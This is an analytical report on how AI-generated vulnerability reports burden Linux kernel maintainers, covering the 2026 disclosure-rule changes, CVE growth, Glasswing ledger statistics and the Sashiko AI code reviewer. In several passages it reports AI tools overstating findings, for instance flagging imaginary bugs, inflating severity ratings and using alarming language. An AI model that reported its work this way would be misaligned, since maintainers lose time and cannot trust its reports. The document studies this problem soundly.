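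Five to ten reports a day is 35 to 70 a week if weekends are as busy as weekdays. At Donaldson's two hours per report, that is 70 to 140 hours of work a week. Closing false reports would have relieved the team when it received ten a week, but by the spring most of the work would have remained.

Tarreau did not know how long this would last. He suspected that people were reporting bugs faster than developers were writing them, so he hoped the team was working through a long backlog. A reader who quoted this hope on 31 March replied that developers would also have to examine new code just as closely before merging it (rgmoore 2026, *Significant raise of reports*).

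In his 17 May announcement of the test version Linux 7.1-rc4, Torvalds wrote that AI reports had made the list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026). The forum account LinuxBot reposted more of the passage in *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc4*. There Torvalds complained of "entirely pointless churn", with people spending all their time forwarding reports to the right maintainers or replying that the bug had been fixed a week or a month earlier.

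These are clerical chores, and better instructions can remove a good part of them. In April, Tarreau had mentioned another chore, begging reporters for patches, which took much of the team's effort. Most reporters were willing to write a patch but hadn't known that it would help.

### Why people keep finding the same bugs

The kernel is so large that two people reading it by hand are unlikely to focus on the same few lines in the same week. People who use language models tend to give the same few models similar instructions, often for a whole subsystem at once, so their searches overlap far more.

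Tarreau tried this himself by asking a model on his own computer to look for one class of bug throughout the kernel's networking code. Without any hint, it found a bug that had recently become public. He argued that if one person's model can find a bug, someone else will probably find it too, and may already be exploiting it.

The chance that someone else has found the same bug depends heavily on how easily a model finds it. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people each run a model independently over the same code. If each run has a 5% chance of finding a particular bug, five people will find it on average, and anyone who does can be more than 99% sure that somebody else has too. If the chance per run is only 0.1%, someone who finds the bug has only about a 9% chance that anybody else has. A reporter sees only their own run, so they can't easily tell which case they are in. They could repeat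 the search a few times. If the bug turns up in most runs, other people have probably found it too.

Duplicates often arrive on the same day, which overlap alone does not explain. A new model might prompt many people to search at once, and so might a newly published fix, because it gives them a reason to look for the same mistake elsewhere.

In early May, Tarreau counted about one duplicate a day and had seen up to three reports of the same bug within two days. If the team was still receiving five to ten reports a day, about 10% to 20% were duplicates. That is a heavy burden, but a lighter one than you would expect from the statement in the kernel's guide that AI-found bugs "systematically surface" with several researchers. The count leaves out people who found a bug but kept quiet about it, and those who noticed in time that a fix was already public.

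Secrecy leads to more duplicate reports. The second person to find a bug can search a public mailing list's archive, and so can their model, but they can see nothing on a private list until the fix comes out. So they write a full report, and a member of the team has to recognise the bug. The longer the bug stays secret, the more duplicates arrive. If a new person finds it every two days and the fix takes two weeks, the team receives about seven reports of it.

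A public patch would reduce that to one if everybody looked before writing, but the repeated fixes for vme_user show that they don't.

### The May decision to treat AI-found bugs as public

In November 2025 Tarreau tightened the plain-text requirement in the kernel's guide to security reports, because AI-generated reports contained so many formatting tags that developers needed an online viewer to read them comfortably. His patches of early May 2026 added the threat model to the guide, to help reporters recognise ordinary bugs.

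Torvalds wanted to go further, and in his reply to Tarreau on 6 May he proposed a rule that any security bug found by AI is public. He argued that a bug is by definition not secret if someone can find it with ordinary AI tools, without special hardware or the resources of a state. He saw secrecy as the only reason to have a security list, and he thought secrecy made bugs harder to fix.

Tarreau thought this "only 99.9% true". He had used such tools to find bugs that nobody else had found, and he said that how the user guides the tool matters a lot and luck matters even more. He would have liked an exception for people whose work others were unlikely to have repeated, such as someone who finds the 0.1% bug in the example above. But he recognized that most reporters wrongly believed they had done something exceptional. Torvalds made the same point to him the next day, saying that "we all think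 we are special" and that the AI bots do too, because people tell them to act as experts.

Peter Zijlstra, another kernel developer, suggested a clearer rule to Tarreau. Anyone who had gone to the trouble of building a full exploit, meaning code that carries out an attack, could use the private list. All other reports would be public, including those with reproducers that only crash the kernel. Torvalds liked how explicit this was. However, a full exploit is weak evidence of effort if a model wrote it.

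Kroah-Hartman wrote to Tarreau on 8 May that after two months of duplicates he would "violently agree" with Torvalds. He added that AI companies make their models' output public by feeding it back into training, or that outside companies at least monitor it. He gave no evidence for this, but the rule is justified without it, because the duplicates showed that several people had found the same bugs.

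Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, told Tarreau on 12 May that he had applied the patches. Under the new text, which Tarreau had posted three days earlier, anyone who identifies a bug with the help of AI "must treat it as public", even if they have good reasons to think otherwise. The text makes no exception for unusual skill, and it is stricter than Zijlstra's suggestion because reporters may not publish any reproducer. They only mention that they have one, and the maintainers can ask for it privately.

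The same patches ended the routine copying of every report to the security team. Experienced reporters who write to a large group of maintainers can leave the team out, but those who write to only one or two people must still copy it in. Tarreau worried that an intimidating report from a language model could be "really painful" for maintainers who had never received a security report.

### The November revision

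On 29 November, shortly before Linux 7.4-rc5 came out, Torvalds merged another 14 patches to the guide. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) explains that the largest one only reorders paragraphs, because six months of small edits had left the text untidy. Two other kernel documents also listed the security team's address. Tarreau thought this might be why many senders had clearly never read the guide, and he removed the address from both.

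The private list is for urgent bugs. According to Pogorelec, a bug belongs there only if attackers can exploit it easily, if it puts many users in immediate danger, and if it lets someone do things that a properly set-up production machine ought to prevent. A bug needs no private report if it is in a file that has a single maintainer and that nobody has changed for over a year, such as the guide's example of a driver for very old hardware. This test measures how active the developers are, not how many people run the code. A file may go unchanged for a year because it works well, and millions of machines may depend on it.

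For the reports themselves, the guide now contains these requirements:

- A newcomer sends one report, copies in the security team, and sends no others until someone confirms that the first is in good shape.
- The report names the exact kernel version or the exact change up to which the reporter has the code. "Latest mainline" is not enough, since developers make several changes an hour.
- The report describes the problem, its effects and what triggers it.
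- It includes a reproducer. Anyone who used AI should test both the reproducer and any patch they propose.
- Everything is in plain text, without archives, binaries or PDFs. If the reproducer needs something bulky, such as a file system image, the reporter sends a script that generates it.
- The reporter answers questions within seven days. After that, the maintainers will most likely drop the report.

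A maintainer can check several of these points in seconds, without understanding the bug. Goodtech's *Linux 7.4 : durcissement des règles de sécurité face à l'IA* describes the limit for newcomers as a trial. The limit matters most when someone sends reports in bulk, because maintainers who enforce it need to examine only the first one. As with a block, a sender can evade it by writing from a new address each time.

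Antipov (2026), in *Нашли дыру в Linux с помощью ИИ — забудьте о секретности*, also advises maintainers to ignore a model's alarming language and judge only the technical facts.

Many of the reporters' AI tools also read the guide. In May, Tarreau noticed that the tools followed his changes well and that reporters were now mostly following the instructions. This makes reports easier to handle, but a well-presented report is now weaker evidence that the reporter took care. A model can write a false report that is short, plain and correctly addressed, but a maintainer can still run the reproducer to see whether it works.

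### How an AI-found bug now reaches the maintainers

The main change concerns which parts of a report are public. Suppose a researcher's model notices that some file-sharing code copies a name out of a network message without checking its length. Under the November rules, the researcher would proceed as follows:

1. They confirm that the bug is still in the current code, write a reproducer and a fix, and test both.
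2. They send the fix to the maintainers and the public mailing lists, like any other patch. The description explains that the code now checks the length of the name. It leaves out which message would overflow the memory and how an attacker could use this to take over the machine.
3. They send the full report and the reproducer to the maintainers privately, with a reference to the public patch so that the maintainers can match the two.
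4. The maintainers run the reproducer with and without the fix. Meanwhile, other developers comment on the patch in public, and automated tests and the AI reviewer Sashiko check it too.
5. Once the maintainers accept the fix, it moves through the mainline and the stable releases as usual.

In May, reporters were supposed to send the report to the public lists without the reproducer, so an attacker who read those lists could learn of a bug before anyone had written a fix. Now the first public message is the fix. A reporter who can demonstrate a bug but can't fix it has nothing to post in step two, so presumably the public part has to wait until a maintainer writes the patch.

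Secret fixes have practical disadvantages. Rudra points out that a fix the reporter hands over privately misses the automated checks, and then somebody posts it to the public lists anyway. According to the May text, a small closed group is also less likely to produce the best fix, because it may overlook legitimate uses of the code and has fewer machines to test on.

According to the guide, keeping an AI-found bug private "would protect nobody", because several researchers tend to find the same bug at once. The guide also says that reporters who follow the procedure will never be blamed for making a fix for such a bug public.

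### Whether a public fix helps attackers

Joshua Peisach objected to the rule on the mailing list on 8 May. He argued that few people actually know about a bug that anyone could find, and that publishing it alerts many more. He asked whether the policy could at least be temporary, since the kernel has a finite number of bugs.

Tarreau replied that this had stopped being true within the last month. He thought criminals were probably already using such bugs and might have been for weeks or months. He also thought that most of the damage comes from "script kiddies", unskilled attackers who run other people's code, and that withholding reproducers slows them down. He gave no evidence about what criminals had, and such evidence is hard to get.

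A rough calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Let q be the chance that an attacker already has the bug, and let r be the chance that an attacker who doesn't have it will work it out from the public patch. Suppose that users get the fix after 14 days if developers prepare it in secret, and after 7 days if they post it at once and work in public. The expected number of days on which an attacker can use the bug is then:

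- in secret: 14 × q
- in public: 7 × (q + (1 − q) × r)

Public handling is safer when r is smaller than q/(1 − q). If q is 10%, r has to be below about 11%, which is optimistic. If q is 50% or more, public handling is at least as safe whatever r is. If working in public saves no time, it is never safer by this measure.

The duplicates are only indirect evidence that q is high, because they show honest people finding the same bugs. The rule that keeps exploit details out of the patch description is meant to lower r. It can't lower r very far, since a patch that adds a length check also shows where the check was missing. Attackers can also give the patch to a language model, and an old fix led the model to the GhostScript bug.

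The calculation also leaves out the developers' time, the subject of Torvalds's complaint. If the two routes are about equally safe, the one with fewer duplicates is better. For a rare bug that took skill to find, the rule probably increases the danger, as Tarreau partly conceded with his 0.1% figure.

### The Zero Day Initiative's mistake

In October 2026, the Zero Day Initiative, run by the security company Trend Micro, apparently sent reports of several unfixed kernel vulnerabilities to the public list instead of the private one, according to Slashdot's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List* (2026). The initiative buys details of vulnerabilities from researchers and passes them on to the software's makers.

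Two of them had a severity score of 9.0 out of 10 and could let an attacker run code on a machine over the network. They affected KSMBD, a file server inside the kernel, and SMB Direct, a faster way of transferring files. 快科技's *手滑毁所有！未修复高危漏洞被全网公开 黑客：谢谢啊* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists at least six vulnerabilities, all scored 9.0 or higher, which conflicts with Slashdot's count of two with such scores. *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 26 October 2026) also reports six exposed flaws. One came with a working exploit that gives an attacker full control, and developers had not yet merged a fix for it.

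Kroah-Hartman was furious, according to 快科技. He told the senders to correct their procedure immediately and said that reports of unfixed vulnerabilities must never go to a public address. This seems to conflict with the May rule, under which anyone who found the same bugs with AI was supposed to report them to the public list. But even in May he had objected to public reproducers and preferred public reports that came with a fix.

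Administrators had no update to install, but they could unload the KSMBD module or block its network port. 快科技 notes that most distributions do not install KSMBD by default, so the danger was mainly to storage devices and home servers that rely on it and are reachable from an untrusted network.

An embargo might have protected these machines less than one would expect from the high scores. The kernel flaw that Heelan's model found in 2025 was in the same file server, so other people may also have been able to find the October bugs with a language model. Even so, waiting for a patch would have let administrators install it on the day they learned of the danger. The November rules would have kept the reports off the public list whether or not anyone had used AI to find the bugs, and if someone had, only the fixes would have been public.

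This difference in treatment depends on how the reporter found the bug, which nobody else can check. A reporter who wants an embargo can leave out that a model found it. And if Tarreau is right about what models can find, many bugs that people find by hand are no more secret than the ones models find.

### How close the rules come to Donaldson's proposal

Donaldson published his article two days after Torvalds merged the revision. The rules already cover much of what he asks for, and some deal with burdens he doesn't address.

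| Rule | Burden it mainly reduces | Does Donaldson ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| A working reproducer | False positives | Yes, as one way of verifying a report |
| An exact kernel version | Reports of bugs that developers have already fixed | Not explicitly |
| The threat model | Minor bugs that senders present as urgent | No |
| Public fixes for AI-found bugs | Duplicates and poor patches | No |
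| One first report, then a wait | Bad reports in bulk | He wants to block repeat offenders |
| Seven days to answer questions | Reports whose senders can't explain them | Yes, in that he expects an explanation |

In the patch that introduced the requirements for AI-assisted reports, Tarreau gave nearly the same reason as Donaldson. He wrote that reports nobody has verified by hand "waste maintainers' time and may be ignored", while those with a verified bug and a verified fix are usually good enough. According to Tom's Hardware, Torvalds also urged researchers to do more than file raw findings. He told them not to send random reports about code they do not understand.

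The kernel developers are more lenient than Donaldson, who would close an unverified report. Their guide treats a failed or missing reproducer only as a reason for serious doubt. Before the May changes, the kernel documentation was blunter: "if an issue cannot be reproduced, it is not exploitable". That is too strict for race conditions, which an attacker can trigger by trying thousands of times even if a maintainer's single test shows nothing. The guide also has no list of people to block, though someone who ignores the instructions may get no reply.

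Reporters who are unsure whether a bug is serious enough should still send it privately. This invites some of the minor reports that fill the list, but turning them away could be worse, because a borderline report takes a few hours to check and a missed kernel vulnerability could affect a great many machines. The instruction would cause less work if it were clearer which bugs are serious enough. In June, Askar Safin complained to Tarreau about a sentence in the threat model that promises users a "fair share" of the machine's resources. Read literally, it would make any unfairness in how the kernel divides processor time a security bug.

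The rules also move work from the security team to the maintainers. When reporters write to the right maintainers themselves, the security team no longer has to forward their emails, but checking whether the bug is real takes as long as before. A false report that a member of the team might have recognised now often goes straight to the maintainers of the code, who may be seeing their first report from a language model.

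## How many AI-found kernel bugs are real, and whether fixes keep up

Nobody publishes what share of the reports to the kernel's security team describe real bugs. The CVE count gives part of the answer, because the kernel's CVE group normally assigns a CVE only after developers have fixed the bug.

### Three times as many CVEs per release

On 28 August 2026 Kroah-Hartman shared a chart of CVEs per release from his slides for the Kernel Recipes conference in Paris. It covers the fourteen releases from Linux 6.9 to 7.2, a span of a little over two years. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) gives about 500 CVEs per release from 6.9 to 6.19, about 1,000 from 7.0, and more than 1,500 for 7.2. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* gives higher figures, roughly 1,200 for 7.0 and nearly 2,000 for 7.2, but on either reading the number has at least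 tripled.

A reader asked whether each release had fixed these vulnerabilities or introduced them in its new code, and Kroah-Hartman answered "Fixed" (unclestephen, 2026, *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз*). He also said in the discussion that 5.15, released in 2021, introduced more CVEs than any other release, so many of these bugs are years old. He joked that "some random tools" had become a bit better at finding bugs in recent months.

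The chart doesn't show how dangerous the bugs are, because the kernel's CVE group assigns CVEs liberally. TechSpot describes the vast majority of kernel CVEs as low-priority or confined to obsolete drivers and features.

In a 22 July email, Kroah-Hartman recommended comparing the files each CVE concerns with the files a company builds into its kernel. He wrote that this leaves about 10% of the CVEs to look at on a "normal" system. For a release with 1,500 CVEs, that would be 150.

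The count of fixes shows that many of the reported bugs are real, because a false report adds nothing to the chart unless a maintainer accepts an unnecessary patch. But 1,500 fixes could have come from 2,000 reports or from 20,000, and the chart doesn't separate AI-found bugs from the rest. A few individual records do identify AI-found bugs. For example, Unclestephen lists four CVEs in Intel's i915 graphics driver that are credited to AI-assisted analysis and that Intel's security staff confirmed.

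CVE publication dates are less informative. According to SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026), the kernel's CVE group published 432 CVEs within two days in July, which alarmed system administrators. Kroah-Hartman explained that he had fallen far behind on reviews during six weeks of conferences and holidays, then caught up over a weekend.

### A quarter to a third wrong

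Kroah-Hartman's estimate that the best models are wrong a quarter of the time comes from the slides for "Linux in the Land of LLMs", a keynote he gave in South Korea on 11 August. In a summary of the talk, *L'efficacité des LLMs pour la recherche de vulnérabilités*, Samuel (2026) gives a range of a quarter to a third and specifies that these are false positives. That fits what Kroah-Hartman had said the week before, when he announced his rule for staging patches and put the figure at a third or more.

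These are the impressions of someone who reads such reports for a living, and he published no counts to support them. He also doesn't dispute most of the reports. A slide from an earlier version of the talk states that security bug reports and fixes "are real".

Testing can remove most false reports. In November OpenAI published the results of a search of the kernel that found 1,724 vulnerabilities, according to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026). The company's AI agents tried to trigger each candidate on a virtual machine and discarded those they couldn't trigger. For 948 of the vulnerabilities, the agents demonstrated that an ordinary user could take full control of the machine, so few of those can be false positives. Kovacs (2026) also reports the figure of 948 in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*.

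Maintainers can already know about a real bug when AI finds it. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, notes that a third of the flaws were already under public discussion. Even so, OpenAI's search found about as many vulnerabilities as developers fix in an entire release. There are clearly more to find, since the search covered only 7% of the code, but multiplying the result by fourteen wouldn't give a reliable total because the agents had picked the part they considered most promising.

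Sorting untested reports takes great expertise in the code concerned, according to Samuel's summary. So kernel developers ask for a fix along with the report. Suppose a model flags a function for never checking the length of its input, when the caller has already checked it. A sender who writes a fix and tests it will find that the program behaves the same with and without it, and may realise that there was no bug.

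This works as a filter only if the sender does the test. Another of Kroah-Hartman's slides shows how to get a fix from a model with the instruction "Fix this code", but a model can also write a patch for an imaginary bug. The slides also mention funding for a full-time developer to help the security team, which gives the team more time to read reports, whatever their quality.

### Eighteen months

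On his last slide, Kroah-Hartman predicts "a rough 18 months", which would last until early 2028. He was gloomier in his July email, where he wrote that it would take 18 months "at the least" and that the number of AI-found issues was still rising.

He blames decades of underinvestment. Companies and developers left bugs in the code because looking for them took a lot of effort and was seldom urgent, and AI has made looking much easier. On this view, most of the reports are overdue work that developers would have had to do eventually, and the people who send them only made it happen sooner. He compares the situation with the year 2000 problem and with the arrival of fuzzers and static analysis tools, which also uncovered many old bugs at once.

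Kroah-Hartman's comparison with fuzzers is less reassuring than he suggests. Kernel developers have learned to live with Syzbot, but it has been reporting bugs since 2017 and didn't run out after 18 months. He doesn't explain how he arrived at the 18-month figure, and a better model could find bugs that today's models miss. His advice to fix what people find today and ignore the "model of tomorrow" is sensible for a maintainer but doesn't help with a forecast.

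### BPF and networking

On 8 November, Torvalds (2026), in *Linux 7.4-rc2*, passed on a claim by Alexei Starovoitov, a BPF maintainer, that BPF fixes were now coming in faster than new reports. BPF lets users load small programs into the running kernel, for example to filter network traffic. Such a program could crash or take over the machine, so the kernel checks each one first and rejects any it can't establish is safe. A mistake in this check may let a dangerous program through, which makes BPF an obvious place to look for vulnerabilities.

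Torvalds called the news "lovely if true". He thought "most other areas haven't reached that point yet", but took the news as a sign that the situation might be starting to improve. Neither of them gave any numbers.

Starovoitov wrote 40 of the changes in rc2. Twelve of these only add or repair tests, and most of the others fix mistakes in BPF. Comparing this count directly with the number of reports would be misleading, because one bug may need both a fix and a test, and one fix can settle several duplicate reports. The count also suggests that BPF's progress owes a lot to one very productive maintainer. Other subsystems may not have anyone who can do the same.

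Networking was in worse shape in August. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes Jakub Kicinski, one of its maintainers, as saying "We are completely overwhelmed." He reported that he and Paolo Abeni had handled 632 patches for the current release and 648 in net-next, which collects changes for the following one. Together they handled about 20 patches a day.

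Kicinski estimated that a third to a half of the 648 patches were low-priority, AI-prompted fixes, clean-ups and clarifications. Many of these may be correct, but they still take time away from more important patches. His estimate is therefore better evidence of waste than the rise in CVEs, although it has little to do with false bug reports. Unclestephen reports that Meta now pays for several leading models to examine networking patches before the maintainers do. This catches some hallucinations, but people still have to review the patches.

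### How a backlog shrinks while reports keep coming

A backlog changes each week by the number of new reports minus the number that maintainers resolve. Suppose a subsystem has 300 open reports and receives 50 more each week. If its maintainers resolve 60 a week, the backlog is gone after 30 weeks, even though 1,500 new reports have arrived. If the subsystem instead receives 60 a week and its maintainers resolve 50, the backlog grows to 600 over the same period.

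The maintainers would be about equally busy in both cases, so you can't tell from a complaint about overload or a record number of fixes whether the backlog is growing. You need both rates, which is why Starovoitov's claim, if it is right, is more informative than the CVE chart.

The incoming reports include false ones. Suppose a team can handle 50 reports a week, whether by fixing the bug or dismissing the report, and that a rule like Donaldson's would block every false report and no true ones.

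| New reports a week | Share that is false | Weekly change without the rule | Weekly change with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | a quarter | +10 | −5 |
| 100 | a quarter | +50 | +25 |
| 100 | nineteen in twenty | +50 | −45 |

At Kroah-Hartman's error rate, the rule lets a team keep up if it was almost keeping up before, but not if it receives twice as many reports as it can handle, because the true reports alone are too many. Such a team needs more people, better tools or less code. The table somewhat overstates the rule's benefit, since no real rule is as accurate as the table assumes and a maintainer can often dismiss a false report faster than fix a true one.

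Deleting code closes all its open bug reports at once. TechSpot mentions that maintainers dropped the ISDN subsystem, which supported an old kind of digital telephone line, along with a batch of old drivers. This code had contained dozens of CVEs. In Linux 7.3 they removed FreeVxFS, which read disks from Unix systems of the 1990s.

A backlog of reports also leaves out bugs nobody has found yet. BPF developers could clear all their open reports and be flooded with new ones again the week after a better model comes out.

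### Thousands of reports waiting for a fix

The most detailed public figures on unfixed AI-found bugs cover open source software in general rather than the kernel. They come from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its strongest models so that they can search for vulnerabilities. The company also searches open source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of the results. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the researcher Patrick Garrity, is a critical review of that ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks down its 7,349 entries as of 2 November:

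| Status in the ledger | Entries | What it means for maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 | Useful work that they have finished |
| Reported to maintainers | 4,866 | Work that may be useful but is not marked as finished |
| Not yet reported | 193 | No work so far |
| Duplicates | 1,654 | Wasted time, if Anthropic sent both reports |
| Withdrawn | 419 | Wasted time, if Anthropic had already sent the report |

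Garrity calls it damning that Anthropic added 11,813 findings to its total between September and November while the ledger gained only 15 fixes.

The figure of 15 is misleading, though. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) lists 629 reported vulnerabilities that maintainers have patched, almost three times the 217 in the ledger. The ledger reveals a finding's details only when its disclosure window closes, so it probably lists many patched bugs as merely reported. In September, Garrity noticed the same gap in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), when the dashboard listed 421 patches and the ledger 202. The dashboard's count rose by 208 in the period for which Garrity counts 15 patches. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) also concludes that part of VulnCheck's criticism rests on a reading that Anthropic's numbers don't support.

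The backlog is nevertheless growing. According to the ledger, Anthropic had sent about 2,300 reports by early September and about 5,100 by November, so maintainers received some 2,800 new reports while they patched 208 bugs. More than half of the reports were at most two months old, and some of those patches will take longer. But if reports keep arriving thirteen times as fast as patches, waiting won't clear the backlog.

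Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a second entry for a bug that the company had already found itself. Most of the 1,654 duplicates therefore point to poor bookkeeping at Anthropic, though a maintainer who received the same bug twice will not care much about the cause. Garrity treats the duplicates as proof of his earlier warning that other people would find the bugs while Anthropic delayed reporting them. This does happen, and he found 18 bugs that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

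He also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are true. The security firms that Anthropic hired confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they examined, but they count a bug as confirmed if it exists, even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainer will never fix it because it is outside the project's threat model. Both kinds of report take up maintainers' time with little benefit to them. The model's severity ratings are also questionable. Of the findings that both the model and the maintainers had rated by September, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

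Anthropic has too few people to check its own results. In October, its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Of the 5,087 reports Anthropic had sent by November, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Sending unchecked reports gets real bugs to maintainers sooner, but it also leaves them to find the false positives.

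### Getting the fixes to users

A kernel fix protects users only once it is installed. In September Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, announced that it would release kernel updates every two weeks to deal with the growing number of CVEs. According to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026), Canonical also aims to offer a safe workaround within 24 to 48 hours of a vulnerability becoming public, and to tell users plainly when none exists.

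If each nine-week release comes with 1,500 CVEs, a two-week update would contain more than 300 fixes, too many for anyone to study one by one before deciding whether to install them. Jan Schaumann, a security architect at the internet company Akamai, made the same point after the 432 CVEs in July. He suggested updating all machines weekly instead, but admitted that long testing procedures and contracts make this difficult for large organisations.

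Kroah-Hartman has little sympathy for such delays. He wants everyone to run the latest kernel, and he cites Android, which regularly updates billions of devices with "one very-overworked developer guiding it all". His slides give the average time before attackers exploit a vulnerability as 63 days in 2018, 5 days in 2024 and minus 7 days in 2026. A negative number means attacks typically begin before the patch is out. In those cases, even a two-week cycle is too slow, and users depend on the workarounds.

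## SquashFS: conflicting demands from AI reviewers and humans

A developer who fixes bugs found with AI may then have to get the fixes past an AI reviewer. In November 2026 this nearly drove Phillip Lougher to give up SquashFS, a file system that he wrote and maintains alone.

### Numbers in a disk image

A file system organises the files on a disk. The Linux kernel documentation's *Squashfs 4.0 Filesystem* describes SquashFS as compressed and read-only. Once someone packs files into an image, the kernel can unpack them but not change them. This suits archives, as well as devices with little memory and storage, such as routers.

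The kernel finds files using numbers stored in the image, such as a table's starting position and its number of entries. An attacker can change these numbers to any value, and if the kernel doesn't check them, it may read or overwrite the wrong part of its memory. Many of these bugs are real but minor, because the kernel's threat model excludes most crashes caused by corrupted images, and attaching an image to a running system normally requires administrator rights. A bug that lets ordinary users read protected files is more serious.

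### What Sashiko checks

Sashiko, the AI reviewer that had commented on one of the vme_user patches, was introduced in March 2026. In *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, Gushchin (2026) wrote that he and his colleagues had worked on it for several months. Google, his employer, pays for the computing, and the project belongs to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports Linux development.

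At its launch, Sashiko used Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro to review every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list and several other lists. It reviews each patch in several stages, which the Linux Foundation's *About Sashiko* compares to a team of specialists. The stages cover the design of the change, its security, its handling of memory and other resources, and whether operations running at the same time could interfere with each other. The model's instructions build on a public collection by the kernel developer Chris Mason, which includes notes on individual subsystems.

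Gushchin tested Sashiko on 1,000 recent bugs that human reviewers had missed and developers had since fixed. It found 53% of them. Some of the others, such as certain build failures, are almost impossible to spot by reading the code. The test doesn't measure false positives, so a tool that flagged every line would have scored 100%. Gushchin acknowledged that false positives are much harder to measure. After reading a number of reviews, he judged that Sashiko was "rarely dead wrong" but sometimes nitpicked.

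The service only reviews patches posted to public mailing lists. The software can also read patches on a developer's own computer and works with models from several companies, according to the Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*. But a developer who runs it privately has to supply the model, while Google pays for the public service. Most authors therefore receive comments where their colleagues can see them, and have to post a new version to find out whether they have dealt with the comments.

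### The argument over noise in March 2026

In *[PATCH v2 0/9] mm/huge_memory*, Stoakes (2026) posted nine patches on 19 March to simplify a memory-management function. Morton had already taken them when Sashiko's questions appeared half a day later. On 21 March, Morton said he would not apply patches "unless all Sashiko questions are resolved or convincingly refuted".

Stoakes, a memory-management maintainer, begged him not to. He had just spent a 13-hour day revising three sets of patches, and Sashiko had failed to apply two of them to its copy of the code, although they applied to Morton's. Pedro Falcato, another kernel developer, found it "almost insulting" to make the AI's review compulsory when review by the expert maintainers was not. He thought Sashiko was useful but should remain optional unless it was better than the maintainers.

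Morton replied with a count based on his own emails that mentioned Sashiko. Patch authors had answered in 22 cases that their patches needed changes, and in two that they didn't. One answer was unclear, and 10 to 15 authors had not yet replied. Morton called this a really high hit rate.

Stoakes pointed out that a review counted as a hit if at least one of its comments was right. He also included ten unanswered emails, which lowered the rate to 22 out of 35, or about 63%. In his experience, only about half of the individual comments were valid.

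Both figures can be right. If each comment independently has a 50% chance of being valid, a review with four comments has a 94% chance of containing at least one valid comment. But on average two of the four are invalid, and the author has to investigate all four to find out which. Morton's count also covers only reviews that he himself had mentioned to the authors, and he may have picked the better ones.

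Exelbierd (2026), in *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*, examined another complaint, that patch authors have to deal with bugs they didn't create. Sashiko's instructions tell the model to read the code around a patch as well as the patch itself. Exelbierd found that most reviews have no comments on code the author hadn't changed, but those that do often have several. Such a comment may be correct, but it presents someone who sent a small fix with an older problem in code they may not know.

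Gushchin argued that a single error rate could not settle this. He thought many developers would want a tool that found every bug, even with 20% false positives. He also said that many of Sashiko's comments are true but not worth anyone's time, though how many depends on who is judging. He considered it unreasonable to make authors address every issue in a model's output, because the output can change from run to run. He would have required answers only to the most serious concerns.

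Stoakes feared that patches would keep changing indefinitely if each new Sashiko run produced new objections. He asked Morton what would happen if Sashiko's comments directly contradicted a human reviewer's. In another email to Gushchin, he added that human reviewers tend to become more accurate over time, whereas Sashiko can keep producing comments indefinitely.

Others were more favourable. In May, Ts'o compared Sashiko with a test service that Intel had long run on its own expensive hardware. Kernel developers had accepted Intel's reports because they were useful and had little enough noise, and the ext4 developers had decided to treat Sashiko the same way. In July, a dispute over Sashiko prompted Torvalds to say that Linux is "not one of those anti-AI projects", according to *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process* (Ferreira, 2026). In November,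 however, Stoakes stepped back from his memory-management duties over AI-written patches, according to *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* (Tom's Hardware).

### Twenty-three patches

By then Lougher had received a run of AI-generated reports about SquashFS. He responded by reading through and testing the code himself, and on 23 November he posted the third version of a large set of patches. It changed 18 files, adding 1,133 lines and removing 422. Lougher described the patches as follows:

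| Patches | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 1–6 | Replace old macros with functions that state the type of each number |
| 7 | Correct a wrong value in the debugging output |
| 8 | Keep Sashiko from getting stuck in contradictions over checks that later patches add |
| 9–17 | Prevent overflows and check data read from the disk |
| 18–20 | Limit how much memory SquashFS can claim |
| 21–22 | Fix problems that Sashiko reported in the first version |
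| 23 | Add one more safety check |

Only four of the patches directly fix issues from AI reports. Lougher said he found the other issues by hand, but that the AI reports inspired the whole set. If so, the reports were useful beyond the bugs they described, because they led the person who knows the code best to review it again. Patches 18 to 20, for example, change code written when SquashFS images were small. With a very large image, that code could try to allocate up to 64 MiB of memory. The new code uses four pages, which is 16 KiB on most machines.

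Patches 9 to 21 have reproducers that show how someone could exploit the existing faults. In some cases, an attacker could tamper with an image to let unprivileged users read files they shouldn't. Maintainers ask reporters for such demonstrations, but here the maintainer wrote them himself.

Sashiko's contribution was mixed. Patch 21 addresses one of its comments and has a reproducer, so at least one comment led to a fault that Lougher could trigger. But Patch 8 was there to stop Sashiko from making contradictory comments, and somebody still had to write and review it and maintain the resulting code.

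### Sixteen bits or thirty-two

Less than six hours after Lougher posted the new patches, David Laight, another kernel developer, objected to them because of the size of the numbers.

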